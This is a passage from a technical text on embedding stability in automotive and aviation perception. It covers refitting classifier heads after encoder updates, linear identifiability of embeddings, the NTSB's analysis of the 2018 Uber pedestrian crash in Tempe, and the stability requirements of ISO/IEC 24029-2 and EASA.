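Compatibility also preserves the old encoder's weaknesses. Suppose the old encoder gave two positions of the car the same embedding. If the new encoder stays within κ of the old one everywhere, its embeddings of these positions can be at most 2κ apart. An engineer who updates the encoder because it confused the two positions therefore has to accept a large κ and change the head.

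### Refitting the head

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update and keeping a set of labelled examples to test it. In the rotation example, the refitted head is 2·z₂ and works as well as the old one. More generally, if the new embeddings are an invertible linear function of the old ones, f_new(x) = A·f_old(x), then replacing a linear head's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw keeps every output the same.

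Refitting a head requires labelled frames, at least 513 for a linear head with a constant term on 512 entries and more if the labels are noisy. Each head must be refitted separately, and the old guarantees for its output no longer apply. If A scales a direction that the head uses by a factor of 0.1, the new head needs weights ten times as large in that direction, and its constant K grows accordingly. The error slope must be measured again, as must any error bound fitted to calibration data.

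### When two encoders must agree up to a linear map

Rotation and refitting both work well if the old and new embeddings are linearly related, and identifiability theorems give conditions under which they must be. The basic result covers models that assign probabilities to labels y through dot products:

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ),

where g(y) is a learned vector for each label and the sum runs over all labels y′. Many classifiers have this form. So do encoders like CLIP during training, with captions in the role of labels.

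Suppose two trained models, (f, g) and (f*, g*), give the same probabilities for every image and label. Choose a reference label y₀ and take the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x). The sums cancel, which leaves

f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) ) = f*(x) · ( g*(y) − g*(y₀) ).

If the embedding has n entries, choose n further labels for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and write these differences as the rows of a matrix B. With B* for the corresponding matrix of the second model, the n equations become B·f(x) = B*·f*(x). Since B is invertible,

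f(x) = B⁻¹B* · f*(x) for every image x.

The same linear map works for all images, and it is invertible if B* is.

The condition on the labels requires at least 513 labels for an embedding with 512 entries, so a classifier with ten classes doesn't meet it, and neither does a network trained only to output an offset. Even with enough labels, two models with identical outputs may have embeddings with no linear relation if the head is itself a deep network, because one encoder can warp its embeddings in almost any invertible way and its head can learn to undo the warp.

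The linear map also need not be a rotation. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves all probabilities unchanged, and so does stretching one direction of the embedding and shrinking the same direction of the label vectors by the same factor. An engineer who relies on this theorem should fit a general linear map and check how much it amplifies perturbations.

In practice two models never give exactly the same probabilities. If the two sides of the n equations differ by a vector of length 0.01, and B shrinks vectors in some direction to a tenth of their length, the embeddings can deviate from the linear relation by 0.1, twice the allowance in the lane-keeping loop. The premise also excludes the most common kind of update, in which a manufacturer replaces an encoder to get better predictions. Once the predictions differ, the theorem no longer applies, and the manufacturer has to measure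 how well a linear map fits.

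## An accident report and the certification standards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its perception system had repeatedly changed its classification of her. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The recorded data appear in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

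### The last six seconds

The system combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The table shows how the label and the predicted path changed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | other (from lidar) | standing still |
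| 4.2 | 72 km/h | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | alternating between vehicle and other | standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
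| 1.2 | 70 km/h | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the object's class label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no velocity, so after most changes the software treated the pedestrian as standing still outside the car's lane. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered almost six metres in the 4.1 seconds between the first detection and the first prediction that placed her partly in the car's path.

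A stable label would not have been enough if it was wrong. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough for the software to use some tracking history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to those classes. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, it could have predicted a crossing from her observed velocity only if it had continually classified her as one.

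At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around her, and the software registered an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as it was designed to do to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, hard braking within the system's limits could not prevent the collision, and the software did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

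We estimate from the recorded speeds that the late prediction was a larger problem than the suppressed second, although the slow build-up of braking made it worse. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. To stop short of the pedestrian within these limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds would have come just in time. Without the suppressed second, but with the same limits and late prediction, the car would still have hit her at about 55 km/h.

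### The part that unstable perception played

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors include Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

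Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed. It also added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians who are not at a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the car braked in time. The result is Uber's own, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping previous positions because the simulation combined several changes.

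The crash shows how software between perception and control can magnify an unstable output. A class label can change abruptly at the boundary between classes, and in this crash each change also erased the velocity estimate. If the tracker keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, a wrong label affects only the object's assumed goal. Any bound carried from the embedding to the steering or brakes has to account for this software.

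The accident report contains no embeddings, so readers can't tell whether the embeddings moved far or merely lay close to a class boundary. The label first changed with the switch from radar to lidar, and the car travelled about 22 metres while the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other". These changes were not caused by a small perturbation of one frame, and a certificate for faint pixel noise would not have covered such a change of view.

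### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes a method for proving that a network's output is stable. The standard, which the British standards body BSI lists as current, defines stability as the degree to which a network's output stays unchanged when its inputs vary. A stability property can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output's variation stays below a threshold, or an open one, such as how large a region is stable.

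A stability criterion has to specify the inputs, the outputs and the expected property. It must hold throughout the stated domain of inputs, so checking only the training or validation images is not enough. The standard also distinguishes proof, which requires formal analysis, from statistical demonstration. A conformal error bound is statistical, so it would not meet the criterion, however well it worked on new frames. Linear relaxation and exact search could meet it for small networks, and a 1-Lipschitz design could do so for networks of any size, as long as the domain is a ball of small pixel changes.

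In the standard's own, more demanding example, all rotations of a car image by up to 5 degrees should still get the label "car". A 5-degree rotation moves the corners of a 224 × 224 image by about 14 pixels, while the pixel certificates described earlier usually cannot cover a sharp edge moving by one pixel. A proof would have to treat the angle as the varying input, as the verified generators do with the camera's position. It would also be local, applying only to rotations of that one image. ISO/IEC calls this a drawback of local properties, but notes that global ones are harder to specify for inputs such as pixels, which have no meaning individually.

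The standard pairs stability with sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. A network with a constant output has perfect stability and no sensitivity, so a designer who checks both properties can detect it. But a note under the definition of sensitivity reverses the relationship, describing a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative.

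A third property, reachability, is the most closely related to safe steering. It concerns whether a machine controlled by the network can enter a set of failure states, given a model of its surroundings. The proof for the taxiing aircraft was a reachability proof. The result is yes or no if the model is deterministic, and a probability if the model is probabilistic.

A reachability proof depends on which events its model of the surroundings includes. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators had encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but the software did not include such crossings among pedestrians' possible goals. If engineers had also left them out of the model, the proof could have succeeded for the software that failed.

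The standard warns that self-attention layers are the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The methods it describes are solvers, abstract interpretation (a family that includes interval propagation), reachability analysis and model checking. Randomized smoothing does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because its certificates have a small probability of being wrong.

### The European aviation guidance

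The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the stability of the training process from the stability of the finished model. Its requirements are in the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human, and Level 2 covers systems that work together with one.

The requirements, which EASA calls objectives, have numbers:

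- **LM-11** requires an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. Replaced training images, wrong labels, noise in the data, a different random start or different training settings could all lead to a different model.
- **LM-12** requires the applicant to verify that the trained model is stable throughout its operating domain. The tests should include ordinary and extreme cases, with disturbances such as sensor noise.
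- **LM-13** requires the applicant to verify the model's robustness in adverse conditions, such as fog and snow, and with adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the operating domain.
- **IMP-09** and **IMP-10** repeat the last two checks for the inference model, the converted version that runs on the aircraft.

EASA uses "stability" for expected disturbances such as noise, and "robustness" for harsher conditions. In the ISO/IEC standard, stability is one of the robustness properties. An engineer who reports a "stability" result under both documents may therefore need two different sets of tests.

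Repeating the check on the inference model is useful because conversion can change the arithmetic, and rounding can invalidate a certificate for a 1-Lipschitz network. EASA expects applicants to need formal methods or similar techniques to confirm that conversion has preserved the model's properties (IMP-06).

EASA, however, accepts test cases as evidence of the trained model's stability. It considers formal methods promising for robustness but describes them as "limited to local evaluations". That is fair for verification tools that examine a region around one image, but less so for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose bound holds for every image, though only for small pixel changes.

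Tests cover less than the phrase "throughout its operating domain" suggests. As calculated earlier, a model that passes on 2,000 randomly chosen frames could still fail on 0.15% of all frames. At thirty frames a second, that is one failure every 22 seconds. EASA also asks that the performance evaluation cover all pairs of operating conditions, which would include the combination of brightness and sun angle that caused failures in the earlier landing study. Ten conditions at five levels each give 1,125 pairs of settings, compared with nearly ten million full combinations. But tests of pairs can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

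In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to the separate fields of aviation. The first proposal was open for public comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

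### Requirements that concern only the output

The table compares what has to remain stable under each requirement.

| Requirement | What it concerns | Where it must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC stability and sensitivity | the network's output | a stated domain of inputs | formal analysis |
| ISO/IEC reachability | the states the machine enters | stated starting states and a model of the surroundings | formal analysis, possibly with a probability |
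| EASA LM-11 | the learning algorithm | changes to the data, random start and training settings | analysis |
| EASA LM-12 and IMP-09 | the model's output | the whole operating domain | test cases |
| EASA LM-13 and IMP-10 | the model's behaviour | adverse conditions | test cases, with formal methods as a possible addition for LM-13 |

None of these requirements limits how far an embedding may move. This is reasonable for a fixed encoder and head, because only movement in the directions that the head uses affects the output. For the design stage, ISO/IEC also recommends identifying the features that a network recognizes and checking separability.

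None of the definitions specifies how much the output may change, so the applicant has to choose a limit and justify it. For a continuous output, the applicant could use the closed-loop theorem to do this. In the lane-keeping example with g = 4/3, perturbations could shift the reported offset by at most 10 centimetres. An engineer could use that figure as the threshold in a stability criterion if the assumptions about the error slope and the controller hold.

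Checking only the output leaves more uncertainty when an encoder serves several heads, because evidence for one head does not cover another. EASA's rule for this case is demanding but mathematically justified. If an applicant keeps the early layers of a trained network and retrains the rest for a new task, the applicant must provide new evidence for all the learning objectives, including both stability objectives.

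The same guidance requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability again after moving to another airport or changing the training software. If only the hardware changes, the applicant has to repeat only the checks on the inference model. These output tests would catch a new encoder that had rotated its embeddings while the steering head stayed the same, because the steering output would immediately be wrong. They could still miss the effect on a separate monitor that compares new embeddings with stored ones, unless the applicant tests the monitor too.

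LM-11 could in principle cover such changes, since it concerns differences between training runs, but it does not specify which quantity should stay the same between runs. Two runs can produce the same outputs with embeddings in different orientations. An applicant who compares only outputs would call the training stable, even though the new embeddings would not be compatible with an old head or an old set of stored embeddings.
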